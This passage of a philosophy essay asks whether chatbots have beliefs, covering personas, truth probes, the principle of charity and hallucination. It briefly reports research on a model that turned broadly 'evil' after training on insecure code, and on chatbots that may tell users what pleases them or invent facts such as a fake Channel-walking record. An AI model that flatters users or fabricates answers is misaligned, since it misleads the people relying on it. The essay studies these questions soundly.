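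Shanahan and colleagues distinguish these characters from the simulator, which is the model together with the software that samples from it. The simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a character can appear to have them as part of the performance. They conclude that a chatbot can't literally assert a falsehood in good faith or literally deceive anyone. Suppose a model finished its training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and it tells a user that France are the champions. They grant that a person who sincerely believed this would behave similarly, but they think the chatbot behaves this way because the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

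An interpretationist will ask why the cause of the answer matters. Attributing an out-of-date belief to the speaker explains the answer and predicts that the same chatbot will give 1986 as the year of Argentina's last win. If the role-play account predicts nothing different, it gives no reason to deny the speaker that belief. The comparison with acting is also incomplete. An actor has her own opinions, which we can contrast with her character's lines, but Shanahan and colleagues insist that a chatbot has no true voice behind its roles. If so, the character's lines can't misrepresent anyone's real beliefs, and an interpreter can reasonably treat the character itself as the speaker.

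Their paper, from May 2023, is mostly about base models. Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer view, on which further training and system prompts give a model a default persona, usually a helpful assistant, whose behaviour the model then predicts. Experiments suggest that such personas have a repeatable basis inside the network. Researchers found that models trained further on the narrow task of writing insecure code took on a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations too. Others have found persona vectors, which are directions in the space of a network's internal states that correspond to character traits. Because of these results, Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates to the list: a persona within a single virtual instance and a persona that belongs to the model as a whole.

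### Madrid and Barcelona

Whether two answers show a speaker contradicting herself depends on who we take the speaker to be. Suppose a travel company's system prompt tells a model to play a tour guide, and it outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain." A teacher has the same model play a student who is very bad at geography, and it outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain." The two sentences can't both be true. But a speaker contradicts herself only if she holds both true, and it is unclear that anyone here does.

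| Who the speaker is | The two answers come from separate conversations | Both come from one conversation, in which the user changes the persona |
|---|---|---|
| The model | a contradiction | a contradiction |
| A running copy | a contradiction only if the same hardware produced both | a contradiction only if the same hardware produced both |
| The conversation | two speakers who disagree | a contradiction or a change of mind |
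| The persona | two speakers who disagree | two speakers who disagree |

The entries assume that each answer is sincere. Someone who takes the model to be the speaker can still avoid the contradiction by treating the student's answer as a performance, just as we don't accuse an actor of contradicting himself when he plays two parts.

Goldstein and Lederman's warning against dividing the system too finely matters because an interpreter who gave every answer its own speaker would learn nothing from one answer that helped her predict the next. Her interpretation would be worthless, even though it might look charitable because no chatbot would ever contradict itself. It would be reasonable to credit the tour guide and the student with different beliefs if each stayed in character through dozens of questions. If the student went on to give excellent directions from the Spanish parliament to the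 Prado, there would be little reason to treat it as a separate believer.

Positing a large speaker has the advantage of simplicity. If nearly every conversation without a special persona produces "Madrid", it seems wasteful to posit millions of separate believers who happen to agree. Defenders of the conversation view can answer that the conversations agree because they all depend on the same weights, much as pupils from one class agree because they had the same teacher.

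The use of "I" in conversations with chatbots doesn't settle which speaker is being interpreted, because the word doesn't always refer to the same thing. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) discusses cases in which a chatbot's "I" has to refer to something beyond the current conversation, as when it describes how later training might improve it. In other cases "I" can refer only to something within the conversation. For example, if a user complains about a remark from last week, the chatbot may reasonably deny having made it. *Position* (2025) points out that a model doesn't recall earlier commitments unless the earlier text is supplied. A speaker tied to one conversation therefore has no record of what the chatbot told the same user in another, which makes it hard to say who could later retract it.

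For answers that depend on what a user has said, the conversation seems the best choice of speaker, because beliefs about that user exist only there. The choice is less clear for general knowledge, because all of a model's conversations share so much of it.

### Sincere answers, performance and compliance

After choosing a speaker, the interpreter still has to find out which sentences that speaker holds true. A chatbot may output a sentence only because its persona requires it or the user seems to want it.

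In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that beliefs and goals best explain them. They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs, because a small change to a question can lead to very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each session creates a different agent. No single goal explains why a chatbot writes poetry on Monday and plays chess on Tuesday, but Tuesday's agent consistently tries to win at chess.

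The other reply they consider is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied outputs. On this hypothesis the system often doesn't say what it believes, so its inconsistent answers are a sign of lying, not of a lack of beliefs. The interpreter can then still attribute beliefs to the chatbot, but she can no longer treat the sentences it outputs as sentences it holds true. She would need situations in which telling the user the truth conflicts with pleasing him. If the chatbot agreed with a proud Catalan that Barcelona is the capital, but booked him a flight to Madrid when he wanted to visit the Spanish government, the booking would be better evidence of what it believed. If its answers varied just as much when users had no apparent preference, the goal of pleasing them would not explain the variation.

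Goldstein and Levinstein look to games for evidence that language models have stable goals. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Mei and colleagues found in 2024 that the older of two versions of ChatGPT proposed more generous splits after it had played the responder. The newer version didn't change its proposals, but it asked for less as the responder when it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the systems can reason about other players. The evidence for lasting goals is weaker, because these results don't show whether the same preferences would persist under a different prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing this.

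Coding agents, which are language models with access to files and programming tools, offer richer evidence. They break a large task into smaller ones, write code, run tests and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that the error is in a certain file. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate to accept this, partly because the user sets the agent's goals. This isn't a strong reason, since an employee's goals at work often come from her manager and are still hers. They have better reasons to hesitate, since an agent may start each session with no memory of the last one and its behaviour is sensitive to prompts.

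Some agents keep a lasting record. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. A program stores each agent's observations, reflections and plans as English sentences in a file, and supplies the relevant ones to a language model when the agent has to decide what to do. One agent began with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in this file. An interpreter needs both to read the file and to check whether the agent acts accordingly, because a sentence that never affected the agent's plans would be only a note, not a belief. The speaker would be larger than a conversation, since it would consist of the model, the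 file and the program that connects them.

Even stable outputs that guide action might not show belief. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) raise the possibility that language models accept things without believing them, a distinction they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. While preparing a defence, for example, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief is supposed to respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can change with the practical situation.

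Suppose a pub quiz's answer sheet wrongly gives Barcelona as the capital of Spain. The organiser tells a chatbot to mark entries according to the sheet, and it marks "Barcelona" correct every time. Its outputs are stable and guide its marking, but to find out whether it believes the answer or only accepts it for the quiz, the interpreter has to change the situation. She could ask it where to send a letter to the Spanish prime minister, or tell it the quiz is over and ask for the real capital. If it then answers "Madrid", it had only accepted the sheet's answer.

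Friedman and Duede's worry extends beyond this case, because everything a model outputs might depend on context in the same way. Its apparent belief, without special prompting, that Madrid is the capital of Spain could be another acceptance suited to the role of a helpful assistant. Varying the prompt can show how far an answer depends on the role, but an answer that stays the same across a hundred prompts might still change at the next one, as a person's might. Some philosophers hold that human beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can believe something in one context and not in another. If they are right, a chatbot's dependence on context wouldn't by itself show that it has no beliefs.

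### Reading truth from a network's activations

Because outputs are uncertain evidence, some researchers look inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't carry over to language models. Ramsey's method, for example, relies on bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

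The numbers researchers inspect are activations, the values that the network's units take while it processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, activations vary from text to text. To find out whether activations carry information about truth, researchers train a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. They run many sentences through the model, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Penguins can fly", and record the activations at one layer for each. They label each set of activations as coming from a true or a false sentence, and adjust the probe until it predicts the labels well from the activations alone. Then they test it on activations from new sentences. If it labels these correctly, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth.

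Probes have worked well in simpler settings. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could identify whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When Li's team altered the activations so that a black piece registered as white, the model's next moves suited the altered board, so the model was using this information to choose its moves.

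Truth is harder to identify than the colour of a game piece. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief to count as one.

| Criterion | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right about things the model should know. | "Madrid is the capital of Spain" comes out false. |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and don't depend on phrasing. | "Madrid is the capital" and "Madrid is not the capital" both come out true. |
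| Uniformity | The same method of reading works for different subjects. | A probe works for cities but not for the sizes of numbers. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its outputs. | Reversing the representation leaves every answer unchanged. |

All four come in degrees. Accuracy is a version of the principle of charity, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, because researchers label the training sentences by what is true and assume that the model is mostly right about them. A successful probe therefore can't independently prove that charity towards a model is justified. It can still be useful beyond the training set, for instance by giving a reading for a sentence whose truth the researchers don't know, but without uniformity they would have no reason to trust that reading.

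Early truth probes did badly on coherence. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that labelled statements with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. So the probes had not detected truth in general. They may have detected something like the familiar association between "Paris" and "capital of France", which is just as strong in the negated sentence.

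In 2022, Burns and colleagues published a method that looked for coherence instead of using true and false labels, but it proved fragile too. Many properties other than truth are coherent in the same way. If most Westerners believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, they presumably don't believe that it isn't, so a probe for popular opinion could pass the coherence test as easily as a probe for truth.

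Later work has overcome many of these problems. Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements along a line in activation space, and that a direction found with one set of statements also works for others. By shifting activations along this direction, they could make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, which is evidence that the model uses the direction. Friedman and Duede also cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues as progress on the failures with negation. Bürger and colleagues argue that there are two directions, one that tracks truth in general and carries over to new topics, and another that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. This would explain the early failures, since a probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot tell the two directions apart.

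These results are much better than those of 2023, and they make it hard to argue that language models carry no general information about truth. They don't yet show that this information functions as belief. Friedman and Duede find no consensus on that in 2026, and note that the evidence that models use the information remains less clear than the evidence for accuracy. Researchers also have to decide which concept to look for. In the Othello model, probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled squares by colour or by whose turn it was. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two coincide in almost any list of well-established facts.

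### Thought logs or behaviour

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets this research the more ambitious goal of finding out which propositions a system believes, desires or merely supposes. Finding concepts in a network isn't enough, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition isn't enough either, since the system might have it as a goal or as a fear about what someone else will do. Chalmers imagines a thought log that lists a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain move will win.

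Chalmers presents the interpretation of AI systems as a new kind of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter starts from a speaker's behaviour, and Lewis's starts from all the physical facts about a person, Karl. An interpreter of an AI system can start from the computational facts, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's total knowledge of Karl was imaginary, but researchers can come close to total knowledge of a network's computations.

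Researchers are much further from knowing what the computations represent. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers located the part of a language model most responsible for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered it so that the model produced "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as we would expect if the change had altered a belief. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", as someone who believed the tower was in Rome would. Probes are also limited, because researchers usually need a separate one for each proposition they want to test, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method from beliefs to goals.

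Friedman and Duede think it is a mistake to start by trying to read a model's attitudes from its internals. A state of mere acceptance could satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria about as well as a belief could. It could be true, fit with the model's other states, occur across many subjects and affect its outputs. Belief differs from acceptance in how it responds when the evidence or the practical stakes change, and a probe trained on a list of true and false sentences gives no information about that. They propose to start by observing systems in a wide range of realistic settings, and to use internal methods alongside those observations. In their view, even perfect access to a model's internals might be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out what it wants.

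This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but it is weaker against Chalmers's programme. His interpreter has the system's inputs and outputs, and complete computational facts would determine what it would output in any situation. So, at least in principle, the interpreter has the behavioural evidence that Friedman and Duede ask for. In practice, nobody can work out from billions of weights how a model would respond when the stakes rise, so researchers have to test it in those situations.

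In the pub quiz, the chatbot's marking is the same whether it has taken on the organiser's error or is just complying with instructions. Internal evidence could help to distinguish the two. Researchers could give a model the answer sheet and train a probe on ordinary statements of fact. If the probe still classed "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" as false while the model marked it as correct, that would suggest compliance. If the probe now classed it as true, the model might have come to believe the sheet, or the probe might have been tracking acceptance from the start. To find out which, the researchers would have to change the stakes and run the probe again.

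## Whether errors and inconsistencies defeat the principle of charity

Cappelen and Dever asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, a question they adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. It answered that Dave Yeates had set the record in 1975 by walking from a beach near Dover to Calais at low tide, in about five hours and two minutes. When they then asked whether it was possible to cross the Channel on foot, it said no, because the Channel is about 21 miles wide at its narrowest point and mostly too deep.

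The principle of charity requires an interpreter to find a speaker largely right and largely consistent, and these answers make both difficult. Hofstadter got similar answers from the earlier model GPT-3 and concluded that there were no concepts behind its output. If language models produce enough answers like these, the principle may rule out interpreting them at all.

### Mácha's argument

The philosopher Jakub Mácha draws roughly this conclusion from Davidson's own principles. The argument of Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, goes like this:

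1. An interpreter can credit a system with beliefs and meanings only if most of what it holds true is true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards.
2. Language models hallucinate pervasively, because of their design, so their outputs don't form a largely true and consistent whole.
3. There are therefore strong grounds to doubt that radical interpretation applies to language models.

In a January 2026 preprint, Mácha concluded that language models "cannot be interpreted as rational agents" in Davidson's framework. The version published in *Philosophies* in March is more cautious and adds an answer to the objection that people make mistakes too. Neither version gives an error rate, and the claim that hallucination is pervasive rests mainly on an account of why it happens.

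Part of that account concerns the training text, which contains falsehoods and doesn't mark which sentences are true. Mácha thinks the deeper problem is that a language model works with tokens, whereas only whole propositions are true or false, and the network has no dedicated place to store a proposition with its truth value. He cites an experiment by De Cao and colleagues, who corrected a model that gave "Namibia" instead of "Windhoek" as the capital of Namibia. The corrected model was less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia, whereas a person who learns about Windhoek doesn't become less sure about Moscow. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, also argue that hallucination is a structural result of the transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, because it is bound to produce fluent continuations.

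We can know why models make errors without knowing how often they make them. A mathematical proof that Mácha discusses is an example. The proof numbers all possible language models and pairs each one with a question. It defines the correct answer to each question as something other than what the paired model outputs, so every model gets at least one question wrong. A more elaborate construction makes every model wrong infinitely often. But a model can be wrong infinitely often and still be right 999 times in a thousand, which is all that charity could reasonably demand. Mácha himself doubts that the proof explains ordinary hallucinations.

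His point about propositions has a different weakness. He accepts that networks represent individual facts, but says they spread each one over many numbers that also help represent other facts. He finds no separate unit for each proposition that someone could change without disturbing the rest. Davidson would hardly have required such separate units in people. On his holistic view, a belief has its content only through its connections with many others, so nobody could change one belief and leave everything else as it was. The Moscow result is a defect, because the capital of Russia doesn't depend on the capital of Namibia. But the defect is in how a model stores what it has learned, and most of the model's answers could still be true.

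### Which questions an interpreter should ask

Chalmers responds to the charge of unreliability that humans also give many wrong answers, and that it isn't obvious why this should undermine belief entirely. If a model consistently gives the right answer on an issue, this suggests a true belief, and if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, a false one. If the answer changes with the prompt, the model may have no stable belief on the issue. Chalmers compares this with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to. He thinks a consistent core is enough for interpretation to begin.

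A follower of Davidson might object that nobody can hold a belief in isolation. Nobody could believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, for example, without believing a good deal about countries, cities and governments. But Chalmers's core can meet this demand if the reliable answers are about connected matters. We would expect a chatbot to be reliable on commonplace facts about countries and cities.

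Whether a model's answers are "mostly true" also depends on what people ask it. Suppose a model correctly answers 98% of everyday questions, such as whether Madrid is in Europe, and 55% of obscure ones, such as who was mayor of a small Spanish town in 1911. Two researchers who test it with different mixtures of these questions could find different overall accuracy rates.

| | 1,000 everyday and 100 obscure questions | 100 everyday and 1,000 obscure questions |
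|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions right | 980 | 98 |
| Obscure questions right | 55 | 550 |
| Total right | 1,035 of 1,100 (94%) | 648 of 1,100 (59%) |

An overall error rate means little to an interpreter who doesn't know how the researchers chose the questions, because the same model can have different error rates on different tests. People who design tests of language models have good reason to prefer hard questions, since easy ones don't show which of two strong models is better. Their results can therefore make a model look less accurate than an interpreter would find it in ordinary conversation.

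Herrmann and Levinstein say that accuracy, like charity, concerns "the right sort of questions". Someone trying to understand an unfamiliar human language starts with whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, not with monetary policy or quantum computing. We could understand a speaker who was wrong about most of economics, but not one who seemed to be wrong about every chair. By this standard, the relevant test is the one with mostly everyday questions, and the model's 45% error rate on obscure questions does not prevent us from interpreting it.

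The right questions for interpreting a chatbot differ somewhat from those for a person. A chatbot that receives only text can't detect whether there are chairs in the room, but its training data contains far more about capital cities than most people have read. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend questions to which we know the answer and on which the model should have true beliefs, given its training data. An interpreter should choose the questions before she sees any answers. Otherwise she could exclude every question the model got wrong as the wrong sort, and anything would count as charitably interpretable.

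Even the story about Dave Yeates contains a lot of truth. Dover is in England and Calais is in France, the water between them is lower at low tide, and a record has a holder and a time. Davidson wrote that "disagreement and agreement alike are intelligible only against a background of massive agreement", and we can recognise the story as false only because we understand it. Mácha could fairly reply that we understand it because it is in English, whatever the model believes, so our understanding doesn't prove that the model has beliefs. But this reply doesn't help him show that the model's outputs are massively false, because most of what the story takes for granted is true.

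### Human mistakes and machine mistakes

Mácha replies to Chalmers that human errors differ from those of language models. A person who says something false usually has a system of beliefs with which she could justify what she says. She is either lying on purpose or has reasoned badly within that system. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same statistical process, and no separate part of it checks whether a sentence is justified.

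But a single process can produce both knowledge and error. When people look into the hollow side of a mask, they see an ordinary face that bulges towards them. Cappelen and Dever say this illusion arises because visual processing relies on the assumption that objects are probably convex. The same assumption usually makes vision accurate, and nobody concludes from the illusion that people can't see. Mácha also assumes what the argument from charity was meant to establish, that a model has no system of beliefs within which it could make a mistake. If he takes this from his account of the architecture instead, his argument doesn't depend on charity.

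Cappelen and Dever accuse sceptics of a "performance–existence fallacy", the error of treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up. A pupil asked for the capital of Missouri may eagerly reply that he flew on a helicopter yesterday, but nobody doubts that he has beliefs.

"Fallacy" is too strong a word. We have reasons besides his answers to credit a child with a mind, including his similarity to us, whereas Cappelen and Dever's case for ChatGPT begins with its correct answers. If correct answers are evidence of understanding, wrong answers must be at least some evidence against it. Cappelen and Dever accept that a system could perform too badly to have a capacity, just as a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten minutes isn't of Olympic standard. So the dispute is about which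 failures are bad enough to show that a system lacks the capacity.

One objection to applying the principle of charity to language models is that they fail too often. Valmeekam and colleagues gave language models hundreds of puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks. GPT-3 produced a workable plan for 1% of them, compared with 78% for humans. Cappelen and Dever reply that success rates depend on the choice of tasks. A model will beat an eight-year-old on some sets of planning problems and lose on others, and a sceptic has to explain why one set matters more. Cappelen and Dever also noticed that ChatGPT 3.5 could already solve various simple block puzzles, and warned that a sceptic who relies on a threshold may soon see a new model pass it.

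Another suggestion is that some errors are too wild to be mistakes. Someone who says that the capital of Missouri is St. Louis, rather than Jefferson City, has made an understandable slip. If she says "grilled cheese sandwiches", we begin to doubt that she understood the question. ChatGPT's answer about the Channel record seems closer to the second case. Cappelen and Dever try to explain it by noting that the question wrongly presupposes that someone has walked across, so no straight answer could be right. If ChatGPT has a powerful compulsion to do what users ask, it might produce nonsense rather than reject the question. They found a similar explanation for its trouble with a well-known puzzle about a farmer who has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat that holds only one at a time. When they changed the boat so that everything would fit, ChatGPT still gave the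 usual series of crossings. When they added a request to read carefully and not assume that the puzzle was familiar, it put everything in the boat at once.

Researchers could test the explanation of the Channel answer by checking whether models invent more when a question contains a false assumption, and less when the user invites them to reject the question. But if we accept this explanation, or any other on which a chatbot aims to please, we can credit ChatGPT with more accurate beliefs only by treating its answers as less sincere.

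Models also fail where we would not expect them to. Someone who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975 has made a small slip in a fairly hard sum, whereas someone who thinks that 1 and 1 make 3 may not be able to add. Cappelen and Dever respond that what is normal for us may not be normal for a language model. Human vision evolved among mostly convex objects and fails with hollow masks, and a model's training may similarly suit it to some conditions and not to others. This fits the river puzzle, where a model trained on the usual version could easily miss a small change in the wording. But anyone could use this idea to excuse any failure by calling the conditions abnormal. The idea is worth little unless it yields predictions, for instance that a model will do worse on an altered version of a famous puzzle than on an equally difficult new one.

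### Rewording, negation and consequence

Charity requires consistency as well as truth, and an interpreter can check for consistency even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a speaker shouldn't say that the number of stars in the Milky Way is both even and odd, though nobody knows which it is. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of coherence covers several kinds of consistency. They apply it to what researchers read from inside a network, but the same checks make sense for a chatbot's answers.

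| What the interpreter varies | An inconsistent set of answers |
|---|---|
| Wording | The speaker accepts "The cup is to the right of the dog" and rejects "The dog is to the left of the cup." |
| Negation | The speaker accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France." |
| Combination | The speaker accepts "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", but rejects the two joined by "and". |
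| Consequence | The speaker accepts "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and rejects "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother." |

Levinstein and Herrmann reported poor results with negation, but these came from probes of older models, so they don't show that the models contradicted themselves in their answers. Berglund and colleagues did study answers, and found what they call the reversal curse. Cappelen and Dever report that GPT-4 was right 79% of the time on questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the time when the question named the mother and asked for her child.

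This striking gap isn't a contradiction, because failing to recall a fact from one direction is different from denying it. A film fan might know the name of Tom Cruise's mother and still not recall who Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological evidence of a similar effect in people. To show the kind of inconsistency that threatens charity, GPT-4 would have to accept the sentence about Cruise's mother and reject its reversal when given both names.

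The Channel conversation contains a contradiction within a single conversation, so nobody can explain it away by attributing the conflicting statements to two different speakers. Whether it matters depends on how common such cases are. Mácha gives no figures, and the figures that Cappelen and Dever discuss come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which developers have long since replaced, so they can't support a conclusion either way about the models of 2026.

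A more useful study would ask a current model a fixed list of everyday questions in several wordings, along with their negations and obvious consequences. It would count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers, because admitting ignorance does not count against a charitable interpretation. It would also report results within and across conversations separately, since it is disputed whether two conversations have the same speaker.

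Such a study shouldn't demand perfection. Suppose a speaker has a 98% chance of answering each of fifty related questions correctly, and her errors are independent. Her chance of answering all fifty correctly is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Nearly two in three speakers this reliable would therefore get something wrong, and a wrong answer can easily contradict a right answer to a closely related question. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people don't have perfectly coherent beliefs either.

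### Invention and ordinary mistakes

ChatGPT made up a name, a year and a time for the Channel record and presented them as fact, which bothers many people more than the record's being false. Mácha compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit. Unlike a liar, who cares about the truth if only to hide it, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Mácha thinks a language model is worse placed than either, because a bullshitter could speak truthfully if he wanted to, while a model has no concept of truth to disregard. If he is right, a model's inventions differ in kind from human mistakes.

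A more ordinary explanation is that training and testing often reward guessing, because a model gets credit for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". An exam does the same if wrong answers carry no penalty. Mácha's own survey of causes supports this explanation. He notes that training on human feedback can make confident hallucinations more common by encouraging models always to answer. An exam candidate who invents a date for a treaty isn't mistaken in the usual way, because she doesn't believe the date she writes down. But she still has many other beliefs, including that a blank answer will earn no marks.

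Chalmers's distinction between stable and unstable answers suggests a way to separate inventions from mistakes. Suppose an interpreter asks a model for the capital of Missouri in ten new conversations. If it answers "St. Louis" every time, it probably has a false belief. If she asks for the Channel record and gets ten different record holders, the model very likely has no belief about who holds it. Unstable inventions don't count as false beliefs, so no number of them can show that most of what the model holds true is false. This is the most serious problem with Mácha's inference from false outputs to a lack of true belief, which doesn't distinguish the outputs the model holds true from the rest.

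The method works less well if each conversation is a separate speaker, because ten different names could then come from ten speakers who each believe the name they gave. Once a name is part of a conversation, the model may also build on it, for instance by describing how Yeates trained for his walk. An interpreter might reasonably say that this conversation now contains a belief about Yeates, much as a person can come to believe a story she made up. To find out, the interpreter would have to check whether the model keeps to the story when something else depends on it, such as advice to a user who wants to repeat the walk. In Cappelen and Dever's conversation, the model abandoned the idea of walking across as soon as they asked whether this was possible.

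### Accuracy learned from human text

Even if a model gives mostly true and consistent answers to the right questions, a sceptic can credit the people who wrote its training text. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose view Cappelen and Dever discuss, holds that language models don't reason or plan but perform "approximate retrieval", recalling something like the relevant text and adapting it. He compares them with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof. Hans was responding to small changes in the posture of his trainer, who could do the arithmetic.

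Learning from other people's words doesn't by itself show that a model lacks beliefs. Most people who believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain also learned it from somebody else. Nor does a model lack beliefs just because it was trained only to predict text. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, yet humans keep track of the truth in many areas as a by-product. A network might likewise keep track of which city is the capital because this helps it predict sentences about Spain.

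Mácha objects that the most likely sentence isn't always the true one. He cites evidence that in large collections of text from before 2020, Pluto is called the ninth planet more often than a dwarf planet, and that the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in print more often than the correct claim. Chalmers answers that developers also reward models for true answers in later training, though imperfectly. Mácha's examples suggest a test, since a system that simply reproduced the most common claim would repeat the myth about the brain. A model that rejects the myth might still be copying one of the many articles that debunk it, so an interpreter should also check whether the model relies on the correct view where it couldn't copy the words from such an article. For example, a user might ask it to comment on a plan for a short story about a man who loses the "unused" 90% of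 his brain.

A printed encyclopedia is also mostly true and consistent, and nobody thinks it believes anything. Charity can therefore be at most a necessary condition for belief. The difference has to lie in what a system does with its information. Herrmann and Levinstein say that attributing true beliefs to a model is worthwhile only if those beliefs help explain its success. A chatbot can use the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain to plan someone's visit to the Spanish government, whereas an encyclopedia only states it.

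Kambhampati's comparison with Clever Hans also raises a question about correspondence, the part of charity that requires a speaker to respond to the same features of the world as the interpreter. Hans responded to his trainer, not to numbers. A language model responds to text, but the text depends on the world. If Spain had moved its capital to Toledo in 1950, people would have written that Toledo is the capital, and a model trained on their writing would say so too. Its answers therefore depend on the facts about Spain, at least up to the end of its training, though only through what people have written.

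## Whether interpretation can fix truth conditions

Suppose an interpreter finds a chatbot accurate and consistent enough on everyday questions for the principle of charity to apply. She still has to work out what its answers mean. Under the principle, she should prefer an interpretation that makes most of them true, but several might do this about equally well.

### Claims about Spain or claims about texts

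On the ordinary reading, a chatbot's sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true if and only if Madrid is the capital of Spain. On a rival reading, it is true if and only if most texts on the subject say that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The rival reading is worth considering because a language model learns from texts, and texts mostly agree with the facts.

In an invented test of 100 sentences, most texts are right about 95, and the model agrees with both the texts and the facts on these. Most texts are wrong about the other five. The model agrees with the facts on three of these and with the texts on two.

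| | Sentences | True on the ordinary reading | True on the rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts and facts agree | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| They disagree, and the model sides with the facts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| They disagree, and the model sides with the texts | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 97 |

The ordinary reading wins by a single sentence. If the model had agreed with the texts on one more sentence, the rival would have won by 98 to 97. It is hard to believe that one answer about, say, how much of their brains people use could change what the model means by "capital". A truth probe wouldn't show which reading is right, since a probe trained on the 95 uncontroversial sentences could be detecting either truth or popularity.

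The kinds of error are more informative than the score. On the ordinary reading, the model made two mistakes because it learned from misleading texts, as a person might. On the rival reading, it made three mistakes about what most texts say, and these are harder to explain if the questions were open-ended. A model that misremembered whom most texts credit with an invention could name any of hundreds of people, so it would be odd if it repeatedly named the real inventor.

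The interpreter can also use sentences about things no text covers. A user types that she has put a red cup to the left of a blue one, and the chatbot answers that the blue cup is to the right of the red one. Nobody has written about these cups, so on the rival reading the answer isn't true. A defender of the rival reading could say instead that a sentence is true when most texts would say so if they covered the matter. But people who wrote about the cups after looking at them would mostly write the truth, so the amended reading gives nearly the same results as the ordinary one and needs a longer explanation.

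Logical words cause more trouble for the rival reading, on which each of a model's sentences is about what texts say. Suppose most texts on the subject say that the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, and none says which. On that reading, "It is even or it is odd" is true although neither half is, so "or" can't have its usual meaning. An interpreter could write special rules for "or", "not" and "if", but the ordinary reading doesn't need them.

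The readings also predict different answers when the facts change. If a user says that Spain moved its capital to Toledo this morning and that no newspaper has reported it yet, a model that believes her should answer "Toledo" on the ordinary reading. On the rival reading it should still answer "Madrid", because nearly all texts still name Madrid.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) holds that if language models have any beliefs at all, these are about statistical correlations between tokens, not about places such as Spain, because models learn only to predict tokens. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) answers a similar objection by arguing that what words mean affects where people use them, so a network that predicts text well may have picked up information about meaning.

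An interpretationist can add that beliefs about tokens explain very little. In an example from *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model lists features of Lu, such as holding office hours and reading French. Anyone could predict this list from the belief that Lu is a professor of French history, but predicting it from correlations between tokens would require a computer.

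### Reference that no evidence settles

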